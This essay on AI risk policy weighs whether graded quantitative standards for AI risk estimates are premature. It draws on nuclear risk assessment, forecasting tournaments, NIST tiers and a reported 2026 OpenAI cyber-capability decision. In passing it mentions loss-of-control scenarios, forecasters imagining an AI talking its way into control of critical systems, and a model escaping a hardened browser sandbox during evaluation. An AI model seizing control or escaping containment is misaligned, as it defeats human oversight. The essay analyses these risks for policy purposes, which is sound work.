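# The objection that graded quantitative standards for AI risk are premature

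## What a graded quantitative standard would require, and what "premature" means

A graded quantitative standard for AI risk would be an agreed document setting out how rigorously AI developers must make and record numerical estimates of the harm their systems could cause. It would have several levels, called rigor grades, and more important decisions would require estimates with higher grades. A grade would rate the rigor of the estimate, not the safety of the AI system, so a company could earn a high grade for a well-supported finding that its model is very dangerous. The idea comes from nuclear power, where engineers have had a written standard for risk assessments since 2002.

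Critics who call an AI version premature argue that the numbers have no empirical grounding, that a standard would make them look more exact than they are, that developers would game it, and that early nuclear risk assessment was more useful for its insights than for its figures. But most of these critics are writing about forecasts of human extinction, limits on acceptable risk, or particular risk models rather than a graded standard, so applying their arguments to one is an inference.

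### Risk models and probabilistic risk assessment

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. They want the two done together because decisions about trade-offs need estimates, and estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete picture of the risk.

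Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the version used in engineering. Analysts break accidents into sequences of events and estimate the frequency of each, as US engineers first did on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the example of a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. A few invented figures can show how the method works.

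Suppose such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Analysts draw an event tree forward from the break, with a fork wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Does emergency cooling start? If not, do the operators connect a backup water supply in time? Only the path on which both fail ends in a damaged core. To find the chance that emergency cooling fails, the analysts draw a fault tree, which runs the other way, from the failure back to the component faults that could produce it. Say the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both push water through a single valve. Cooling fails if pump A AND pump B fail, OR if the valve sticks. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, and the valve sticks one time in 1,000, the chance of losing cooling is about 0.0001 + 0.001, or 0.0011. If the operators fail one time in ten, then:

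core damage frequency = 0.001 per year × 0.0011 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000011 per year

That is about once in nine million years. A full PRA repeats the exercise for every event that could start an accident and adds up the results.

The valve contributes ten times as much to this figure as the pair of pumps, so adding a third pump would barely reduce it. That conclusion holds however wrong the guess about pipe breaks is. The total is less robust. If both pumps share an electrical supply that is dead one time in 100, the total rises about tenfold, even though the figures for the individual pumps and valve stay the same. NRC analysts pay particular attention to faults like this, which can disable several components at once.

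The NRC also warns that PRA results "can't be reduced to a single number". Analysts report a range of values for each outcome, and the range widens as they trace an accident's effects further from the reactor. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage and has relatively small uncertainties, because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. A Level 2 PRA also covers the radioactive material that escapes. A Level 3 PRA adds the resulting illness and economic loss, which depend on factors such as wind, and it has the largest uncertainties. An estimate of deaths or economic losses from AI is probably closer to a Level 3 PRA than to a Level 1.

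An AI risk model has the same structure. In a simple example, criminals make 100 ransomware attacks a year on hospitals. One in five gets in, one in four of those spreads far enough to shut down the hospital's systems, and each shutdown costs $2 million, so the yearly loss is $10 million. If an AI system lets the criminals make 150 attempts and get in 30% of the time, with the other figures unchanged, the loss rises to $22.5 million. The $12.5 million difference is the uplift, the increase in harm that comes from using the AI. These figures are invented too, but SaferAI, the research organization where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has built models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in much the same way.

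Records of past attacks might supply the starting figures, but the increase from 20% to 30% is harder to estimate. An analyst would typically ask experts what the system's score on a test of hacking skill implies for real break-ins, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Touzet and colleagues stress that such a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk.

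Even people who want to use the method disagree about how far it carries over to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts and later analysis, argues for quantitative models. It also points out that classical PRA assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, which is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The problem of the shared power supply arises here too, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current AI risk models treat the parameters as independent. The paper describes an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues that gives bands of risk, with the assumptions written out, instead of point probabilities drawn from failure records.

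### How the nuclear standard grades an analysis

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS) jointly publish the nuclear standard. The current edition, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), covers the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity at reactors running at power. Its grades of rigor are called capability categories. According to a companion document on what happens after core damage, ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015), the categories measure how detailed, plant-specific and realistic an analysis is. In Category I, analysts may use generic data as long as they account for the plant's unique features, and may set bounds on a release without describing it realistically. Category II requires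 plant-specific data and a realistic treatment for the accident sequences that matter most. Category III requires both for every sequence.

Pessimistic assumptions do not qualify an analysis for a higher category. ASME/ANS give the example of hydrogen, which damaged fuel can release into the containment building. A cautious analyst might assume that all the metal cladding in the core reacts, which yields the most hydrogen possible, and that the gas spreads evenly through the building, which may leave it too thin to burn. A finer model might show pockets concentrated enough to threaten the building if they ignite, a danger that the seemingly cautious analysis would have missed.

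Reviewers grade a PRA on each requirement separately, not as a whole. They expect a typical PRA to meet Category II in some parts, Category I in others, and perhaps no category in a few places. A PRA can support a decision if the parts that the decision relies on are good enough for it. The requirements specify what an analyst must do but not how, so a new method can qualify if it passes peer review.

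This scheme does not set how much risk is acceptable. The NRC's guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) covers whether a PRA is sound enough to support a decision. Other guides cover the decision itself and have officials weigh the risk figures together with traditional engineering and qualitative factors. A reactor owner who meets the standard gets a lighter review, because NRC staff can skip an in-depth check of the whole PRA and concentrate on its key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns.

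The standard had three categories until 2022, when the committee dropped Category III and kept Categories I and II. ASME/ANS explain in the foreword that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter to risk, and that a standard should state minimum requirements. The 2024 edition makes only minor changes to the 2022 text (ANS, 2024). The 2009 edition, which the NRC endorsed in its 2020 guide, has all three categories. For anyone drafting an AI standard, this history is a warning against including a top grade that describes an ideal analysis no decision needs.

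The committee issued the Level 2 document in January 2015 as a trial-use standard, before every method was ready. It set a period of 24 months for testing and comment, later extended to 36, and asked users, among other things, whether a realistic technique existed for meeting one of the Category II requirements on human error. This is some evidence that a profession can write a graded requirement before it is sure anyone can satisfy it. However, both documents exclude sabotage and other deliberate attacks, while Jackson and colleagues concentrate on criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also cover some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and an accident standard may fit those rather better. For deliberate misuse, the nuclear standard is a precedent for grading analyses in general, but it offers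 no tested way to grade an estimate of what an adversary will do.

### Four acts that people run together

Arguments about "quantifying AI risk" tend to mix up four things that a developer, a standards body or a government might do. In the hospital example they come apart easily:

- Making a risk estimate. An analyst works out that a new model would add $12.5 million a year to ransomware losses.
- Publishing it. The company releases the figure, with its range and the reasoning behind it.
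- Standardizing how developers make and grade estimates. A standards body lays down what evidence must stand behind the step from 20% to 30%, and what grade the estimate earns if that evidence is a benchmark score and five experts' opinions.
- Setting a risk threshold that decides deployment. A regulator, or the company itself, rules that a model may not ship if its estimated harm exceeds some limit.

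Existing practice already separates some of these. In the general risk management standards described by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, risk analysis establishes how likely and how severe a harm is, and a later stage, risk evaluation, determines whether the risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues likewise treat modeling a risk as a technical question and leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate. Nuclear practice shows that a profession can standardize estimates without setting an acceptable level of risk in the same document. Producing a graded estimate doesn't require publishing it either, since a developer could send it to a regulator in confidence.

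Most AI companies currently rely instead on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger safeguards regardless of the estimated probability of harm. A company can use one without doing any of the four things above, but the thresholds are vague. Jackson and colleagues note that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", applied to help with biological weapons, addresses the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently.

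The four acts are separate, but publishing a risk estimate, grading it and holding it against a limit all depend on someone being able to make an estimate worth having. Making one does not depend on the other three, so someone who thinks it reckless to decide by a number whether a model ships can still want companies to produce such numbers, and to produce them under a common rule.

### The objection, premise by premise

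Put together from its usual parts, the objection runs as follows.

1. Numerical estimates of catastrophic harm from AI have no empirical grounding: nobody has checked them against observations that could have shown them wrong.
2. A standard that graded such estimates would lend them false precision, so that readers took them for more exact than the evidence allows.
3. Developers would game the standard, choosing inputs, methods or scope to get the result they wanted while meeting the letter of the rule.
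4. Early nuclear risk assessment proved its worth through what engineers learned about their plants more than through its numbers, and the standard came 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study.
5. Therefore it is too early to adopt a graded quantitative standard for AI risk.

The lack of grounding affects estimates first, then everything that relies on them. The dispute keeps returning to this premise because it is the only one that could undermine all four acts at once. It is most damaging to thresholds, where an ungrounded figure would determine a decision.

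The worry about false precision is that a figure will mislead its readers. An analyst who keeps a wide range in a working file misleads nobody, but the figure can mislead once a company publishes it, a standards body gives it a grade that outsiders mistake for a certificate of accuracy, or a regulator compares the middle of a very wide range with a precise limit.

Companies have an incentive to game risk estimates when a good result benefits them. The incentive is strong when a threshold decides whether a model can be deployed. A graded standard also creates one to the extent that a good grade brings lighter scrutiny, as it does for reactor owners. Publishing the estimates creates a weaker incentive, through the company's reputation. A company that makes estimates only for its own engineers has little reason to fool itself, although it may still do so.

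The nuclear lesson supports making estimates. If engineers learned from drawing the trees, AI developers should draw them too. Jackson and colleagues, who want quantification, agree that building a model is useful before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks on the way to harm. The premise is a reason against standardizing the numbers early and against basing thresholds on them, but it is less relevant to whether they should be published.

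Calling a standard premature implies that it would be right later, but some of the objection's premises may not weaken with time. Grounding could improve as incidents and experiments accumulate, and false precision would fade as it did. But if the harms in question are so rare that no observation will ever bear on them, the objection is to having such a standard at all, not to its timing. The incentive to game the standard would weaken only with better checking by outsiders. So a critic who relies mainly on gaming should probably drop the word "premature" and say that the standard is a bad idea until someone other than the developer can verify the inputs.

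The conclusion also depends on a premise that critics seldom state, which is that waiting does less harm than starting early. Whether that is true depends partly on what the law already requires of developers in the meantime.

### What current rules require

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to systemic risk modeling (Measure 3.3) and systemic risk estimation. They must use "state of the art" methods for both. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the Code does not define these methods and that the field has no consensus on what they are.

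By contrast, according to the same paper, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk", meaning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also requires them to publish their risk assessments and the safeguards tied to them. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define which harms count, but they don't set a probability above which a model may not be released. They are therefore not a full risk threshold, which would limit probability and severity together. California's law, like the EU's, largely leaves the method of assessment to the developer, as do the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 developers signed in connection with the Seoul summit.

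European rules already call for one of the four acts, estimation, and Californian law for another, publication, but neither sets a common standard for how developers make or grade estimates. A critic can reply that an estimate need not be a number. Touzet and colleagues count descriptive categories and scored scales as risk estimation, and cite the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A developer persuaded by the objection could try to meet its duties with such categories or scales. It would still have to defend its method as state of the art, and because that term has no agreed definition, the developer would be the first to judge what it means.

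## The case that AI risk numbers have no empirical grounding

Letting each developer choose its own method makes sense only if some method produces meaningful numbers. Some critics think none does for the gravest harms. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), both computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest version of this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They examine estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which people in the AI safety community often cite when arguing for regulation. They do not discuss graded standards.

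They object to governments using these numbers to justify policy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models should give everyone who would have benefited a reason they could accept, and a probability alone is not such a reason. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. They do not object to researchers making such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies that find them useful in private.

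### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can offer a skeptic three kinds of support for a probability: records of similar events, a reliable theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgment backed by a good track record.

Insurers price a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, and the choice matters more in some fields than in others. Estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the class, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years studying forecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species,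 the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these because none bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power that a human-level AI would need by assuming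 that it must perform about as many calculations as a brain, and assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

The remaining basis for a risk estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can have sound intuitions they cannot explain. But an intuition has to draw on past cases or some grasp of the mechanism, and a forecaster who has neither is making up a number. A formal model would not entirely solve this, because it cannot supply the probability that it is itself wrong, and a careful forecaster would have to guess that probability.

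The last point applies to every risk model, including a nuclear plant's, and nuclear engineers use numbers anyway. They also have no reference class for the accident as a whole, since nobody has records of a core damage accident that happens once in nine million years. The analyst in the earlier example reached that figure from pump failures and operator errors, which are common enough to count, and from knowledge of how the plant fits together. So analysts can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe if the steps leading to it have precedents and they understand how those steps connect.

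### What the forecasters said

Forecasts of extinction seldom have that structure. The best-known set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

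The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the estimates of their lowest quarter were so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell them from zero on the graph. Experts in the top quarter and superforecasters in the bottom quarter therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, after months of trying to persuade each other. The written explanations contained few quantitative models. Participants speculated that an AI might talk its way into control of critical systems, accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to suit its computers, or leave to look for resources in space.

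A spread this wide matters for cost-benefit analysis. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 30 million lives, and a 12% chance means 960 million. But disagreement alone does not show that every estimate is baseless, because one of the groups could be right, so critics also have to show that nobody can tell which one is.

Later studies have not closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group 0.12%. The most recent figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They concern a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than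 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures can't be compared with the 2022 medians to show a trend, but they show how much an estimate can change when one assumption about the future changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the AI safety cause. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. They add that scoring rules encourage forecasters to aim high when they are unsure. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.002% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1%. But 1% is the correct probability for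 that person to give, so the example doesn't show that scoring rules inflate estimates.

They give less attention to reasons why forecasters' estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for politics, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, forecasters had clearly underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. If rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe, as the 2026 panel believes, people who expected slow progress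 may have set their risk estimates too low.

The same results weaken some of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who does use the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, but on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

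### Why a track record settles so little

A forecaster with no historical data or theory to cite can still point to the accuracy of their past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone a credible source on alien landings. They also give a less obvious reason to discount past accuracy, based on how people score forecasts.

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score on each question is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she said 80% for rain and it rains, she scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. If it stays dry, she scores ln 0.2, or −1.61. Scores closer to zero are better.

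Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same except that she never goes below 1%, even when the real chance is one in a million. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

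To see why, suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and F forecasts 0.1% while G forecasts 1%. Each time the event doesn't happen, F beats G by about 0.009 points. The one time in 1,000 that it does, G wins by 2.3 points because G gave it a higher probability. On average, F gains about 0.007 points per question. But only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and F and G do equally well on all the others. F's average lead across all questions and true probabilities is therefore only about 0.000025 points.

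Luck far outweighs a lead that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so a typical score lands about 0.32 points from the average. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Reducing it from 0.32 to 0.000025, the size of the lead, means dividing it by nearly 13,000, which takes the square of that number, or roughly 160 million questions. A 95% chance of a correct ranking takes even more. In general, if G never goes below some floor ε, F's lead is proportional to ε² and the number of questions needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier rule, which scores the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the lead is proportional to ε³ and the number of questions to 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion in this example.

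The logarithmic rule penalizes mistakes in the other direction much more heavily. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks from the data. Much of the luck in their example comes from F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, the luck would cancel wherever they agreed, and by the same arithmetic about 100,000 questions would be enough, only about 1,000 of them on events rarer than 1%. An assessor could also check G more directly by collecting 300 unrelated events to which G gave a 1% chance. If none of them happened, that would suggest G's estimates were too high, because the chance of such a result would be less than 5% if 1% had been right each time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

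However, the assessor still needs hundreds of rare events similar enough that success on some is evidence about the others. An insurer may have them, but nobody has 300 independent cases in which humanity could have gone extinct. The scoring argument therefore shows that a good record on ordinary questions reveals little about how someone handles very unlikely ones, but it does not add a separate barrier for every rare event. For human extinction, the remaining obstacle is the lack of a reference class.

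The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of the tournament's participants on resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so people who wanted to follow the best performers would not know whether to raise or lower their own risk estimates.

On the tournament questions that have resolved, the participants' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, although they did not clearly beat extending the current trend. Organizers can also reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, rather than waiting until 2100 to score them. This method worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither combining forecasts nor rewarding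 people for predicting one another's helps if everyone shares the same bias. The tournament's published medians could make the problem worse, because future participants who want to match one another can start from them.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) requires a reasonably complete list of the ways a nuclear plant can fail and failure rates for its parts, rather than anyone with a record of predicting meltdowns. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose AI has neither such a list nor such failure rates.

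The case starts with failure rates. Engineers developed fault trees and similar techniques for hardware, where parts break at random and people can measure how often. Software fails systematically. If two parts of a program sometimes alter the same data at the same moment and corrupt it, the failure will recur whenever the timing does, until someone changes the design. Unlike a pump, the program has no failure rate of its own, because how often it fails depends on how often those circumstances arise.

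Software engineers have long had this problem. For functions whose failure would be dangerous, their safety standards require increasingly rigorous development techniques instead of relying on measured random failures. That is a precedent of sorts for grading rigor without good failure rates. However, those standards govern how engineers build a product, while an AI standard would grade an estimate of the harm an AI system might do. Khlaaf doubts that the approach would be enough for machine learning, because developers design the learning process but do not decide what the model learns.

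Her other objection is that nobody has defined where a general-purpose model will operate. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, so its makers specify the conditions it is built for. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. General-purpose models came onto the market without specified operating conditions, and she considers their overall risk intractable because they have so many possible applications.

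Jackson and colleagues, writing three years later about risk models for the most advanced systems, add that new capabilities can shift the probabilities suddenly and that outcomes depend on what attackers and defenders do. They also point out that any sequence missing from a PRA counts as zero. Suppose the AI system in the ransomware example also helped criminals corrupt patient records, at a cost of $10 million a year, and nobody had modeled that. The estimate of $12.5 million would be little more than half the true figure, and a range drawn around it would not account for the missing losses.

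Participants in their workshop suggested that many current AI risk models therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can help a developer find the most damaging pathways or compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe enough. Models built from listed scenarios tend to underestimate risk, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think intuitive forecasts of extinction probably overestimate it. Anyone grading an estimate would need to know which method produced it.

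The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit among people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and researchers. They considered thresholds like the one US aviation authorities use, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar limit for advanced AI, because the systems are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, and there is little data on past incidents. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was itself new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

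That reply addresses the newness of AI better than its generality. A reactor in 1975 was a fairly new machine, but it had one main job and its designers knew its parts and layout in detail. The objection about incomplete lists is strongest against a single figure meant to cover everything a general-purpose model might do, and weaker against an estimate for specific harms in a specific setting.

The engineers who raise the problem mostly draw that second conclusion. Khlaaf proposes that assessors define an operating domain, including the application, the users and the parts of the system through which harm could arise, and then rate each hazard within it by probability and severity. The probability can be a number or a word on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable". She does not specify how to determine it, which is the hardest part for a quantitative standard. In the framework by Wisakanto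 and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge, access to the outside world and areas of impact instead of starting from familiar disaster scenarios. This should help them find more hazards, but they still cannot prove that they have found them all.

### Whether the science is ready for a standard

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The warning covers AI standards of every kind, so whether it supports the critics of graded quantitative risk standards depends on how mature the science of AI risk estimation is.

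The plan sorts topics into three tiers by urgency and readiness. Topics in the first tier are ready for standardization now. Those in the second, such as measuring the energy that AI models consume, need more scientific work. Those in the third, such as explaining how a model reaches its outputs, need foundational research. Risk-based management of AI systems is in the first tier, which looks like an endorsement of what supporters of a graded standard want.

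NIST's decision to put risk management in its first tier of topics for standards is probably consistent with the lack of metrics for judging AI systems by their performance. A topic belongs in that tier if the science supports a standard on at least one part of it, and for risk management the mature part is process. NIST points to its own risk management framework and two international standards, and considers process-oriented frameworks especially important because those metrics are missing. It wants more foundational work on how organizations should determine and apply their risk tolerances.

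Measurement methods are also in the first tier, again with exceptions. NIST calls for more study of which tests work best for safety risks and how to evaluate an AI system's effects on people in realistic settings. A quantitative risk model depends on answers to both. So the first tier probably covers documentation rules, such as requiring developers to record their assumptions, sources and ranges. It is much less likely to cover the sort of rule a rigor grade would need, such as how much evidence justifies moving from a benchmark score to a 30% chance of a successful break-in.

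Procedures for checking compliance are in the second tier because they depend on a base standard that does not yet exist. This weakens the case for postponing a standard until outsiders can check compliance with it.

NIST arrived at these tiers by qualitative judgment and expects to revisit them. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), the newer edition, made only minor editorial changes, so the classification essentially dates from July 2024. SaferAI published its quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks only in December 2025. The tiers are therefore weak evidence about the state of the science today, but Jackson and colleagues reported a lack of consensus in September 2026, which suggests that NIST's caution is not yet out of date.

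### From extinction to ransomware

Narayanan and Kapoor find three kinds of support missing for forecasts of extinction, but all three are available to some degree for estimates of yearly losses from one kind of cyberattack. There are plenty of past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. There is also something like a theory, since SaferAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. And forecasters can build a track record by comparing their predictions with the FBI's figures.

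They are much weaker for uplift, which AI risk models are meant to estimate. The Institute's median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so no FBI report can show whether the $24 billion difference was right. Incident records rarely indicate whether the attackers used AI, and as more criminals rely on it, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison. Jackson and colleagues conclude that estimates of uplift may eventually depend on experiments with recruited participants. Such an experiment could test the step from 20% to 30% in the ransomware example, but no experiment could test a similar estimate for extinction.

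Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of AI benchmark scores and economic effects. They consider these more achievable because the events are not unique, so a forecaster's record on them is informative. But they warn that a well-defined question may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters. They agreed with a 96% forecast that machines would match humans on certain graduate exams before 2040, but thought it had little bearing on policy because exam performance does not even show whether AI will replace workers. Similarly, performance on a hacking benchmark does not show what losses a hospital would suffer.

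How well evidence can ground an estimate depends more on how rare the event is than on its subject. Records of ordinary ransomware, for example, would reveal little about the probability of a cyberattack that shut down a country's power for a month. The 2026 panel considered harms that fall between these two in rarity when it estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, much closer than the two groups' estimates of extinction risk in 2022. Their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and the public's median was 35%. But if such events happen, they will provide evidence for later estimates.

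Participants in the OECD discussion warned against applying one standard to every domain, because cybercrime is an established problem and the risks of autonomous AI are more novel. A graded standard could accommodate this difference by giving a ransomware estimate a middling grade and an extinction forecast the lowest grade or none at all. It would also serve one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations, that forecasts come with an account of their method and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They do not propose grades, and they might well think a written explanation is safer than a label.

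A critic could still object that the standard would then work best for the risks that least need it. Insurers and banks already have reasons to estimate ordinary cyber losses. For catastrophes on the scale that California's law singles out, there are few records, so estimates depend more on experts' guesses.

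## The case that graded standards discipline judgment

The case for quantifying experts' guesses about catastrophic harm starts from the fact that AI companies already act on those guesses. A company that releases a model has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone there wrote down a probability. SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that when a company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards begin, it also chooses how much risk to tolerate, even if it never states the amount.

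SaferAI illustrates this with a conversation its staff often had about ASL-3, a set of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. One person thinks ASL-3 is too weak because some scenario could kill more than a million people and seems quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. Asked whether that is acceptable, the second person says yes, because getting much lower looks infeasible and inaction has risks too. The two disagree about the odds and perhaps about how much risk is tolerable, and they would not have discovered this by arguing about the threshold alone.

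Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want companies to publish their numbers even if they are guesses. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they reviewed five companies' safety frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025 and found no provision for putting probabilities on risks. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it thought that capability was too poorly understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding does not justify the omission, though a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would.

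SaferAI hopes the numbers will lead to better thresholds, while Collman and colleagues expect honest numbers to show that continued development is reckless. Neither group proposes grading the rigor of individual estimates; SaferAI's ratings, from 0 to 5, cover a company's risk management as a whole. Using their arguments to support a graded standard is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one.

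### What a reviewer could check in "cannot rule out"

A decision from August 2026 shows what supporters of graded standards object to. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

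OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

A reviewer could compare the announcement with the definition and, given access, confirm that the pauses happened. But the reviewer could not check the reasoning that led to the pauses, because OpenAI gave no named test, score or probability. "Cannot rule out" would be true whether the chance that Astra had crossed the line was 2% or 90%. The definition is also loose. Two experts could watch Astra break into six of twenty well-defended systems, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether six counts as "many".

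In OpenAI's defense, the notice was brief, described preliminary results, and concerned an ability rather than the probability of harm. Doubt is also a good reason to pause. A rule requiring the company to finish a risk model before pausing would have been worse than no rule.

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives reviewers much more evidence to check. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Outsiders with access to the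 model could try to reproduce these results.

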